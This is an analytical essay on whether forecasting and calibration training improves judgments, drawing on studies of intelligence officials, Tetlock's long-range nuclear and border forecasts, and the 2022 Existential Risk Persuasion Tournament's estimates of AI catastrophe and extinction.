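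Lowering everyone's certainty would shrink this bias but not remove it. Friedman recommends that analysts weigh several possibilities together instead of judging one at a time. In 2002, US analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to build centrifuges for enriching uranium. The tubes were for conventional rockets, and the analysts might have taken that possibility more seriously if someone had asked them to divide 100% among the likely uses. The same advice makes sense for AI, because a question that names only one outcome, such as people losing control of an AI system by 2040, may lead people to give a higher estimate than one that also lists the alternatives. Wording also affects estimates of very small probabilities in other ways, which these pairs weren't designed to test.

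The officials were even more overconfident about forecasts than about facts, and even more inclined to believe the statement. The forecasts included whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022 and whether Liz Truss would become Britain's prime minister. Friedman couldn't make the two kinds of question equally difficult, so the forecasts may have been harder. Only 2,546 of the judgments, about 4%, were forecasts. The trial is therefore mainly evidence about how a lesson affects people's confidence in facts, whereas nearly every question about AI risk requires a forecast.

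### A longer course for intelligence analysts

A lesson that works by lowering confidence should worsen the judgments of underconfident people. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, found signs of this after a much longer course. They tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a three-to-four-hour online course sold by Hubbard Decision Research. One of the analysts' organizations had used the course before and wanted to know whether it worked.

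The course taught analysts two main ways to check an estimate. In the "equivalent bet test", someone who feels 80% sure of an answer imagines a choice between two bets. One pays $1,000 if the answer is right, and the other pays $1,000 if a wheel with an 80% chance of winning comes up. If they would rather spin the wheel, they are less than 80% sure and should lower the estimate. Otherwise they should raise it, until the two bets seem equally good. In a "premortem", analysts assume that their answer is wrong, think of reasons why, and revise it. They also took six practice tests and got feedback on each.

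Kelly and Mandel measured the effect with two tasks about the populations of cities. In one, analysts judged whether statements such as "New York is larger than Tokyo" were true, and said how sure they were, from 50% to 100%. In the other, they gave a range they were 90% sure contained a city's population. If they were well calibrated, about 90% of their ranges would contain the correct population.

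The analysts' ranges were much too narrow before the course and far better calibrated after it. But on the true-or-false statements, the analysts were already underconfident, and the course made them more so. Their accuracy was 80% before the course and 76% after it, a difference that could be due to chance. Since they became more underconfident while their accuracy fell, their average confidence must have fallen by more than four percentage points.

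Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mostly made analysts less confident and did not improve their sense of what they knew. A better sense of what they knew would have led analysts to widen their ranges and become more confident about the true-or-false statements, but their confidence about the statements fell. Kelly and Mandel also point out that the analysts who improved most on one task were not the ones who improved most on the other. This is weaker evidence, because the changes on the two tasks should also have been correlated if the course had lowered some analysts' confidence much more than others'.

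There was no control group, so some of the change may have come from taking the test a second time. The course also covered overconfidence much more than underconfidence and taught analysts to start with extremely wide ranges, which could have improved their results on that task without any deeper learning. A course that gave equal attention to both errors might do better.

*Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* provides a similar hint. It compared 34 residents who received feedback on their diagnoses with 35 who did not. Feedback did not improve calibration overall. An exploratory analysis found that it made residents less sure of their correct diagnoses but did not significantly change their confidence in incorrect ones.

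Trainers therefore need to know whether a group is overconfident or underconfident before they try to correct it. This can be hard to guess, even for people in similar jobs. Officials answering a quiz were badly overconfident, but Mandel and a colleague found underconfidence in 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian government intelligence unit. Friedman suggests that review within an organization may restrain its staff's instincts, sometimes too much. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* warns that telling analysts indiscriminately to beware of overconfidence will mainly produce underconfidence, and so give decision makers less informative assessments. Several cautious reviewers may already have softened an official report on AI risk, and training its writers to be less certain could make it even less informative.

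### When moving toward 50% helps

Friedman advises officials to treat outcomes that seem likely as closer to 60% than 90%, and those that seem unlikely as closer to 40% than 10%. This advice would have worked well on the quiz but would work very badly for rare events.

Changing a forecast improves its expected Brier score if the new probability is closer than the old one to how often such events happen. For example, raising a forecast from 10% to 40% improves the expected score if such events happen more than 25% of the time, the midpoint between the two forecasts, and worsens it if they happen less often.

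| Type of event | Original forecast | Expected score | Revised forecast | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements officials rated 90% likely, of which 57% were true | 90% | 0.354 | 60% | 0.246 |
| Statements officials rated 10% likely, of which 32% were true | 10% | 0.266 | 40% | 0.224 |
| Events that happen 10% of the time | 10% | 0.090 | 40% | 0.180 |
| Events that happen 1% of the time | 5% | 0.012 | 30% | 0.094 |

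In the last row, if the event is a disaster, the forecaster was already too pessimistic. About ten out of 1,000 such events would happen, but a forecast of 5% implies fifty and a forecast of 30% implies three hundred. Revising the forecast from 5% to 30% makes the expected score about eight times worse, even though the advice the forecaster followed would have helped most of the officials on their quiz.

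When the frequency of an event is known, it is a better starting point than 50%. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* found that the scientists in charge gave their trials a 72% chance, on average, of closing on time, but only about 13% did. Their average Brier score was 0.52. Saying 50% every time would have scored much better, at 0.25, and a rule based on the base rate scored 0.14.

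There is no agreed base rate for human extinction caused by AI. Telling everybody to be less certain would bring their estimates closer together, because someone who gives extinction a 1% chance would go up and someone who gives it 95% would come down. But neither would have learned anything about AI, so the convergence would not be evidence of better judgment.

### Giving officials numbers, and asking for them

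Forecasting courses teach people to state probabilities as percentages, which many intelligence agencies discourage. Critics often object that numbers make guesses look scientific and so encourage rash decisions. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this objection on 407 officials at two US military colleges and 3,017 people recruited online.

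In the first experiment, participants read about imaginary decisions, such as whether to send special forces to rescue three American aid workers from ISIS in Syria. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the suspected compound, and others read that there was a 65% chance they were there. Participants rated their support for the raid on a seven-point scale, and how strongly they favoured waiting for more information.

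If anything, numbers made people more cautious. Among 199 officials at one college, average support for the raid was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. Among 208 officials at the other college, who also considered a drone strike and aid to a foreign army, numbers reduced support for action by 0.10 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among the online participants, numbers reduced support for action by 0.45 points.

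Some of this caution may have arisen because participants who saw numbers thought the raid was more dangerous. Their version of the story gave a 35% chance of harm to civilians, while the other version said harm was "unlikely". Friedman and colleagues cite an earlier review in which people took "unlikely" to mean about 16%. Either way, the experiment doesn't support the fear that numbers make officials reckless.

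It is unclear how extra caution would affect AI policy, because approving an AI system and regulating it are both actions. An official who reads that a system has a 10% chance of causing serious harm might hesitate to approve it, or might hesitate to support a new law until more evidence arrives. The experiment measured support only for military and security actions.

The second experiment asked people for their own estimates. The 208 officials at the National War College answered 35 questions, mostly about facts, using either percentages or seven phrases that ran from "remote" to "almost certain". Friedman and colleagues converted both kinds of answer to the same scale before scoring them. This time, officials who used percentages scored 14% worse, though the gap fell to 6% or 8% when the researchers interpreted the phrases differently.

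The officials who used percentages did worse because they gave more extreme answers, averaging 26 points from 50%, compared with 19 points for the officials who used phrases. Asking for phrases instead of percentages reduced certainty by about as much as the two-minute lesson did in the later trial.

Friedman and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between percentages and phrases among the more accurate half of participants, and suspect that training or extra effort would largely remove the disadvantage of percentages. That may be too optimistic, because if percentages make people less accurate, excluding the least accurate participants will remove many of those most affected, and the gap will shrink for that reason alone. The two-minute lesson is better evidence that training can help, since it made officials less extreme when they answered in percentages.

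Officials were also overconfident when they answered in words. In the larger set of surveys, Friedman had some officials use phrases, and the statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time. They did better with statements they gave a "remote chance", which were true 12% of the time.

Phrases also lose information that good forecasters can supply. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, rounded 888,328 numerical forecasts from a geopolitical tournament into categories like the ones intelligence agencies use, and the forecasts consistently became less accurate. The loss could matter a great deal for AI risk, where much of the disagreement is about small probabilities. In the scale used in the 2017 experiments, "remote" covers 0% to 14%, so an official who gives an AI catastrophe a 1% chance and one who gives it a 10%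 chance would both call it "remote".

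## Forecasts over 25 years and the shortage of resolved questions

Friedman could score most of the officials' answers immediately, and the Good Judgment Project waited less than a year for most of its outcomes. Researchers studying forecasts for 2100 can't wait for the outcomes, but they can score old long-range forecasts instead. Few of these survive in usable form. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, notes that past forecasters often used wording too imprecise to judge, and that the information needed to check a forecast may be secret, untrustworthy or missing.

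### Nuclear weapons and borders

One usable set of forecasts comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 for forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years. The last came due in 2022, and *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports the scores.

Both groups judged whether each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons and back this up with a test. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes. Four people in 1988 and eleven in 1997 counted as proliferation experts, and nine in 1997 counted as border experts. Respondents in 1997 were told to claim expertise only if they had written on the subject. The non-experts were highly educated generalists.

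The table gives average Brier scores on the 0-to-1 scale, where lower is better. The last column shows the score from giving every case the same probability, equal to how often such events happened. This is a demanding comparison because no forecaster could have known that frequency in advance.

| Topic and horizon | Share of events that happened | Experts | Non-experts | Same probability for all |
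|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Accuracy fell with time on both topics, but the error grew about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. Expertise improved forecasts about nuclear weapons but made no detectable difference to those about borders.

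Almost all of the experts' advantage was in discrimination. Across the three horizons, the experts' scores on nuclear weapons averaged 0.034 and the non-experts' 0.057, and calibration accounts for only 0.001 of that gap. Over 25 years, experts assigned an average probability of 72% to the cases in which a country did go nuclear, while non-experts assigned 52%. Training to reduce overconfidence would have done little for these non-experts, because they were already fairly well calibrated and what they lacked was knowledge about Pakistan and North Korea.

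In a reply to commentators, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), Tetlock and colleagues measure discrimination directly. Their measure is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had received a higher probability than a randomly chosen one that did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. On nuclear weapons, experts' scores fell only from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25, and non-experts' scores fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, both groups' scores fell from about 0.86 to about 0.75.

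Tetlock and colleagues favour an explanation from the political scientist Daniel Treisman, one of the commentators, that expertise helps most where causes are regular but not obvious. A country needs known materials and a strong motive to build a bomb, whereas borders move for many local reasons. Progress on AI benchmarks may be somewhat like building a bomb, because it depends on measurable things such as computing power. But there are no past AI catastrophes from which anyone could learn the regularities.

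In the same reply, Tetlock and colleagues wonder whether a checklist could create "instant experts" on a topic like proliferation, by asking whether a state has the technical and economic means and whether its leaders think the benefits outweigh the sanctions. They suggest testing this in a tournament from 2024 to 2049. AI policy staff could learn such a checklist in an hour, but someone would first have to know which questions to include.

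### How much weight three countries can bear

All the proliferation in the study comes from India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues found the experts' advantage highly statistically significant, but their test compared 126 averages, one for each combination of candidate, survey year and horizon. These averages are far from independent (Pakistan alone supplies six), so the result is less certain than the test implies.

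The researchers acknowledge other weaknesses. They chose slow-moving topics to give forecasters a reasonable chance of doing well, and they asked them to assess about one country a minute. Forecasters had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, so anyone who thought an event had a 3% chance had to put zero, and 65% of all answers were zero. History could also have gone differently. Experts gave Iran a 52% chance of going nuclear within 25 years, while non-experts gave it 46%, and Iran did not go nuclear. When the researchers rescored the forecasts as though it had, the experts' advantage grew slightly.

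The paper's projections to 50 and 100 years deserve little weight. The proliferation experts still beat someone who always answers 50%, but that is very easy when events are this uncommon. Over 25 years, always answering zero would have scored 0.12, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50% (lower is better).

One finding does point to something a short course could teach. If an event has a constant chance f of happening in each period, its chance of happening at least once in T periods is

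P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

A 20% chance over five years therefore becomes 36% over ten and 67% over 25. Forecasters who began at 10% or more mostly raised their later estimates by less than a constant risk would imply, though the proliferation experts came closest. The same arithmetic applies to AI. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 1% chance every year from 2027 may not realize that this implies a chance of about 52% by the end of 2100. Training could make the annual and cumulative estimates agree, but it could not establish whether the 1% was right or whether the risk stays constant.

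### A million resolved questions

In *The knowability of the future* (PNAS, October 2026), Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University and colleagues checked about a million resolved questions and contracts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. On the first three, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents on a one-dollar contract implies a 70% chance. Metaculus combines forecasts without trading. The questions covered twelve subject areas and horizons from hours to years.

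Events happened about as often as the platforms implied. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), a news report on the study, calibration was already good a quarter of the way through a contract's life. Later gains in accuracy came mostly from better discrimination, as participants learned which events would happen.

This is encouraging for questions that run for a few years, but it does not directly support forecasts for 2100. It also concerns the combined forecasts of crowds, whose members' errors partly cancel out, a benefit that an official forecasting alone does not get.

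The platforms also consistently overestimated the chances of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated those involving elections. The overestimates resemble the officials' readiness to believe whatever statement Friedman put to them, although the errors on elections were in the opposite direction. AI questions are at least partly about technology, so a crowd's forecast on AI may need adjusting even when the platform is accurate overall. But the bias for AI could be larger or smaller than the bias for technology in general, or even reversed.

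Good average calibration is also weak evidence that forecasts of very rare events are accurate. Forecasting 1% for events with a true frequency of 0.1% barely affects a Brier score, and the error would be just as hard to see on an ordinary calibration graph.

Markets have another difficulty with distant questions. A trader who pays 50 cents for a contract worth 60 expects a 20% return. That is excellent if the contract pays out tomorrow, but over five years it is under 4% a year, and the trader may prefer a savings account. Wrong prices on distant questions can therefore persist. Traders have no incentive to bet on human extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect the winnings.

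More skilled forecasters wouldn't remove the shortage of resolved questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. Researchers still have to test how far that success extends to other kinds of question, and AI forecasts of distant events, like human ones, can't be scored until the outcomes are known.

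### How large a training trial would have to be

For benchmark questions, a proper trial of forecasting training is feasible. The number of people it needs depends on the size of the effect, measured in standard deviations of people's scores. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level, a trial with two equal groups needs roughly

n = 15.7 / d²

people in each group, where d is the effect. The one-hour course improved scores by about 0.6 standard deviations in year 2 and 0.3 in year 3. Detecting effects of those sizes takes about 45 and 175 people per group. If the effect on AI questions were half the smaller one, the trial would need about 700 per group, because halving the effect quadruples the number.

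Recruiting 350 people for two groups of 175 may be feasible, since Friedman's comparison of the two-minute lesson had 1,332 officials. Finding enough questions is harder. The effects of the one-hour course were measured in people who each answered dozens of questions, which averaged out much of their luck. Suppose, for illustration, that luck accounts for half the variation in people's average scores after 40 questions. After only ten questions, luck would contribute four times as much variation, total variation would be 2.5 times as large, and the trial would need about 435 people per group instead of 175.

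Adding participants can't fully make up for a shortage of questions, because everyone in the trial is scored against the same course of events. If a course made trainees more cautious about AI progress and progress was slow over the next two years, the trainees would beat the control group on nearly every benchmark question. If progress was fast, the same course would look harmful. A trial with a thousand trainees would measure the course's effect over those two years very precisely, but it would give little idea of whether the course would help in the following two. A good trial would spread its questions over several subjects and years, and include some on which caution about AI progress gave no advantage.

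Resolved questions accumulate slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, about three years after the tournament. The tournament covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI.

### Learning from a catastrophe that does not happen

Questions about catastrophe have a problem that more recruitment cannot fix. If one forecaster gives a catastrophe by 2100 a 0.1% chance and another gives it 20%, the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to an outcome shows how strongly that outcome favours one of them.

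| Outcome | First forecaster | Second forecaster | Evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 99.9% | 80% | The first, by about 1.25 to 1 |
| Catastrophe | 0.1% | 20% | The second, by 200 to 1 |

If no catastrophe occurred by 2100, someone who had initially trusted the two forecasters equally would put only about 56% on the first being right and 44% on the second. Shorter periods would provide even less evidence. If the second forecaster spreads the 20% evenly over the years to 2100, ten years without a catastrophe favour the first by only about 1.03 to 1. A catastrophe would be far more informative, but nobody would be left to learn from it if it caused human extinction.

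Forecasts of nuclear war are an example. In 1997, Tetlock's proliferation experts put the chance that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat within 25 years at 11% on average, and non-experts put it at 18%. None was used, so the experts earned better Brier scores. But if the two averages are treated as single forecasts, this outcome favours the experts by only about 1.09 to 1. The two groups gave almost the same probability for the next hundred years, 40% and 42%, so even a firm conclusion that the experts were better forecasters would not have changed anyone's long-run estimate much.

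Tetlock and colleagues recommend scoring forecasts of catastrophe with a logarithmic rule. The score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and lower is again better. If the catastrophe happens, a forecaster who said 0.1% scores 6.9 and one who said 20% scores 1.6. Their Brier scores would be 1.00 and 0.64, a much smaller difference. The logarithmic rule therefore gives forecasters a stronger reason not to dismiss the possibility of a disaster, but if no disaster happens, it provides no more information than the Brier score does.

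### Scoring forecasters against one another

In 2022, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock proposed reciprocal scoring as a substitute for scoring forecasts against outcomes. It rewards intersubjective accuracy: two teams that cannot communicate predict each other's median answer, and members earn more the closer they come to the other team's median.

The incentive depends on how each team expects the other to answer. If team A believes that team B is competent and has access to the same evidence, A's best guess at B's answer is usually whatever the evidence supports. Team B reasons the same way about A, so both teams have a reason to research the question carefully, even though no one will ever check their answers against what happens.

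Some evidence suggests that this works on ordinary questions. In a 2021 experiment, Karger and others found that people rewarded by reciprocal scoring forecast about as accurately as people rewarded for being right. Atanasov and Himmelstein compared many ways of spotting skilled forecasters without using past accuracy, and found that intersubjective measures and forecasting behaviour, such as how people update, were most strongly linked to accuracy. Both studies needed questions with known answers, so they can't establish that agreement is linked to accuracy on questions about 2100, where forecasters have much less evidence to guide them.

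The main objection is that reciprocal scoring may reward shared error. A forecaster who believes that an AI catastrophe has a 10% chance, but expects the other team's median to be 2%, can expect the best score by answering 2%. If each team expects the other to repeat a figure from a well-known survey, both can score perfectly by repeating it. Organizers can record the 10% by asking forecasters separately for their own beliefs, but forecasters still get no credit for that answer.

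In the proliferation forecasts, scoring against a panel of generalists would have penalized the knowledge that made the experts more accurate. Experts gave Pakistan an average 71% probability of acquiring nuclear weapons within 25 years, and non-experts gave it 51%. If the penalty were the squared distance from the non-experts' average, an answer of 71% would receive a penalty of 0.04 and an answer of 51% would receive none. Pakistan did acquire nuclear weapons, so the actual Brier scores for those answers were 0.08 and 0.24, where lower is better.

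The choice of panel would matter even more in a trial of training. A course that teaches everyone to start from the same comparison class will make trainees' answers more alike and help trainees predict one another's answers. If the organizers scored trainees against other trainees, the course would seem to improve their judgment even if the comparison class was badly chosen. The organizers would need to score both trained and untrained people against skilled forecasters who had never taken the course, and preferably against a panel whose members already disagreed about AI.

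## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. The tournament brought together superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, climate change and biological risks, and paid them partly for persuading one another. The organizers hoped that months of argument would bring the two groups' estimates closer, but few people changed their minds. By the end, the median AI expert still thought AI was about eight times as likely to cause human extinction by 2100 as the median superforecaster did.

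### Participants, stages and payments

Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock applied for funding in the summer of 2021. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that the philosopher Toby Ord had recently published a widely cited table of his own risk estimates, and that nobody seemed to have put such questions to a large group. In March 2022, Karger and colleagues wrote that forecasting tournaments were "misaligned" with the goal of producing useful forecasts of existential risk.

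To find experts, the organizers wrote to people in universities, companies and think tanks and asked their own contacts to spread the word. About 500 people applied, and analysts used their publications and work history to decide who counted as an expert. Karger calls the group a convenience sample, since it consists of people willing to spend four months on the project and may not represent AI experts in general. Only about ten of the experts specialized in nuclear risk.

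The tournament had 169 participants, probably 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. One of the institute's posts, co-written by Bridget Williams, gives that split, but another reverses the two numbers. Karger recalls between 80 and 100 experts and about 100 superforecasters, which fits the first version better.

Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, with experts from all the subjects mixed together, and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, the organizers merged these teams so that superforecasters and experts could argue with each other on an online platform. Finally, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants explained their forecasts in writing at every stage, producing more than five million words.

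All participants had to answer the questions about catastrophe and extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each also got a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions, on topics such as the cost of the most expensive AI training run. The organizers spent about six months on definitions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" to mean anything from annoyance to extinction.

The organizers set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 to reward accuracy on the shorter-run questions. They also gave cash prizes to people whose teammates voted their comments and explanations the most useful. On the long-run questions, they asked participants for their own estimates and for predictions of what superforecasters and experts would say. Only the predictions could earn money. The medians that the organizers emphasize come from participants' own estimates, so participants had no financial reason to shift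 these towards an expected consensus or to work hard on them.

Karger describes no forecasting training in the tournament's design. Participants could read long definitions and one another's comments, but they had nothing like the Good Judgment Project's course. Some superforecasters had presumably taken that course years earlier, though others had not.

### Estimates for 2100

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. It defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, according to *The Extinction Tournament*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the results. Genghis Khan's conquests and the Black Death each killed about 20% of humanity, but over decades, so perhaps no event in recorded history meets even the definition of a catastrophe.

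The table gives the median estimate in each group. For AI and nuclear war, the experts are specialists in that subject.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' estimate as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% | 6 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
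| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% | 7 |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | about the same | 1 |

The experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the probability of extinction caused by AI differ by less than three percentage points, but an official who multiplies the probability by the cost of extinction will value prevention about eight times as highly with the experts' figure as with the superforecasters'.

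The two groups agreed about asteroids, so the experts were not simply more alarmed about everything. Geology and astronomy supply a rough base rate for natural disasters, and both groups seem to have used it. They also gave similar answers about global warming and how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency, both topics with plentiful past data. They disagreed most about events with no precedent. A lesson on comparison classes would probably have done little to close that gap, since both groups already used good classes where they existed.

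Experts and superforecasters differed less about AI technology than about its consequences. Experts expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of capabilities, by 2046, and superforecasters expected one by 2060. Experts thought an AI system would have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and superforecasters said 2050. But experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% or 3%. In a survey after the tournament, the organizers asked for the chance of AI-caused extinction if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, existed by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.38% to 1%, a third of the AI experts' estimate without that assumption.

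Research assistants identified the main themes in the written arguments. The more worried participants expected faster progress, thought it would be hard to align AI systems (make them act on human values), and expected people to keep deploying powerful systems despite this difficulty. The less worried expected progress to slow, perhaps because of regulation or limits on data, and trusted people to solve alignment or not to use systems that looked dangerous.

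### How far the estimates moved

Before any discussion, the AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction caused by AI was 6%, and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap had shrunk from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, and the experts' median had gone from twelve times the superforecasters' to about eight times. Both medians fell, and the gap narrowed only because the experts' fell further.

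Karger told Rodriguez and Harris not to put much weight on this change. It was statistically significant only if one treats the forecasts as independent, which they weren't, because participants had been talking to each other for months. News about AI safety during the tournament might also have reassured the experts. The tournament had no comparison group that forecast over the same months without debating, so nobody can say how much of the change came from the debate.

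Many participants also dropped out, including 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters, according to a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* who cited the full report. Dropout can change a median even when nobody changes their mind. Suppose five experts give estimates of 1%, 3%, 6%, 10% and 20%, for a median of 6%. If the two most worried experts leave, the median falls to 3%. Karger considers the dropout a big problem for measuring changes in belief but not for the final medians, because those who stayed changed little and those who left probably wouldn't have changed much either. This reasoning holds only if those who left started with views similar to those of the people who stayed.

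The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, the institute asked a few of the forecasters whether they wanted to revise their estimates. According to Astral Codex Ten, they mostly did not.

### Confirming evidence and distant feedback

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that the stalemate may have arisen because participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more freely on long-run questions, where they were in little danger of embarrassment. They say the stalemate would be more puzzling if participants were Bayesian agents, who revise their probabilities by exactly as much as each piece of evidence justifies.

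In support, they report that people who were very worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts on the long-run questions but not on the short-run ones. These people also overestimated the long-run AI risk that other participants would forecast, as they might if they had mostly been reading people who agreed with them.

Both findings fit the explanation, but neither is strong evidence for it. Someone can believe that AI will be disastrous in 2070 without having any unusual opinion about 2024. Karger says in the interview that an exponential curve is hard to tell from a flat line near its beginning, so people who disagree about where AI is heading may still agree about the next two years. When the researchers compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the least worried third, they found little difference in median short-run forecasts. The lack of feedback also protects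 both sides, because a superforecaster who says 0.38% is no more likely to be embarrassed before 2100 than an expert who says 20%.

People could overestimate others' forecasts because their own colleagues are worried. Reciprocal scoring could also lead to overestimates, because someone who thinks the evidence supports a 20% risk and believes the other participants are competent should expect them to reach a similar figure.

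A better test would be to tell a randomly chosen group of forecasters that a panel would soon examine their reasoning, then compare their search for evidence and their long-run estimates with those of the other forecasters. If the explanation is right, it also matters for forecasting courses, because the Good Judgment Project's trainees knew they would soon see their scores. People who forecast well under those conditions might search less honestly when nobody will check.

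### Knowledge of AI and selection into the field

The experts may have been more worried because they knew more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, gives this some support, since the respondents least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. But the concern may have come first, because worried people have more reason to read about AI safety. The survey also found that many people highly skilled in machine learning had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, so AI experts do not necessarily know much about AI risk.

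It is unclear whether the XPT's experts knew much more than the superforecasters. In an account quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters more worried about AI, reported feeling as well informed about AI risk as the experts on the same team and noticing nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, although each participant saw only a small part of the tournament. The two groups also made very similar forecasts of AI's benchmark scores in 2030. If the experts did know more, it was about AI's long-run effects, and nobody can yet check whether they did.

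Selection probably explains more of the initial gap. People who fear AI are more likely to make a career of studying its risks and to volunteer for a four-month tournament about extinction. About 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many members of that movement give AI risk a high priority.

Selection could also have worked in the opposite direction. Three superforecasters told Karger they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks, so those who joined may have been more worried than those who stayed away. Some of the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to take part. Effective altruism also does not explain the gap on nuclear war very well. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that people in the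 movement tend to rate nuclear extinction as unlikely. Ord, a prominent member, had given nuclear war a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. Existential catastrophe is a broader category than extinction, yet the XPT's nuclear experts gave extinction alone about 0.5%.

Selection gave each side in the debate a reason to discount the other. If mostly worried people enter a field, their worry is weak evidence that its subject is dangerous. Superforecasters who reasoned this way would have been right to give the experts' opinions less weight, but they would still have needed to answer the experts' arguments.

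### Complaints about the debate

Several participants thought the arguments were never properly debated. McCluskey complained that the organizers had spread the debate over 59 questions, and wanted to focus on a few cruxes, such as when unaligned AGI would become dangerous. Many of the superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, and McCluskey could not find a way to get them to examine that progress more closely.

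In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, others described the work as slow and tiring. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time the original reasoning had faded from memory. This person had about a dozen teammates, mostly identified by anonymous usernames. Another doubted that comment threads were suited to such complex topics and had wanted to set up calls. Someone else wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

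Karger accepts part of the criticism. He read the discussions as they happened and found some excellent, while others "felt like two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". In one typical exchange, an expert cited Ord's estimates, a superforecaster dismissed them as one philosopher's opinion, and the two got no further. Karger now thinks the tournament asked too many questions and should have given the debates more structure.

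Karger also replies that critics of any such study can say participants should have spent longer on it. The XPT's participants put in more effort than those in earlier surveys of these risks, and the institute reports that even the most active rarely changed their minds, so weak engagement is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A later project tested that explanation more directly by giving a small group far more time to argue about AI alone.

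### Different starting assumptions

People can also share all their evidence, reason perfectly and still disagree, if they start from different assumptions. Bayes' rule for updating a probability is simplest in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × L

L is the probability of the evidence if the catastrophe is coming, divided by its probability if the catastrophe is not coming. Suppose an expert starts at 6% and a superforecaster at 0.5%, the medians for their groups, and both accept reassuring evidence with L = 0.5. The expert's estimate falls to 3.1% and the superforecaster's to 0.25%. Both have updated correctly, but the expert's estimate is still about twelve times the superforecaster's.

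The final medians were 3% and 0.38%, fairly close to this pattern. The resemblance may be an accident, given how many people dropped out, but a failure to converge is not enough to show that anyone was biased.

Participants' starting assumptions often came from their choice of comparison class. According to McCluskey, sceptics remembered that other technologies, such as the internet, had affected economic growth less than people predicted, and inferred that those who predict the biggest effects tend to be wrong. Forecasting courses teach this kind of reasoning, but participants worried about AI would reject the internet as a comparison for a machine that can outthink people.

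Estimates were also highly correlated across risks, with people who gave higher estimates for AI tending to give higher ones for nuclear war and biological risks. Karger suspects that participants differ in how fragile they believe the world is, and later research on worldviews pursued this possibility. Some people may also be too pessimistic or too optimistic about everything. In either case, learning more about AI would do little to settle the disagreement.

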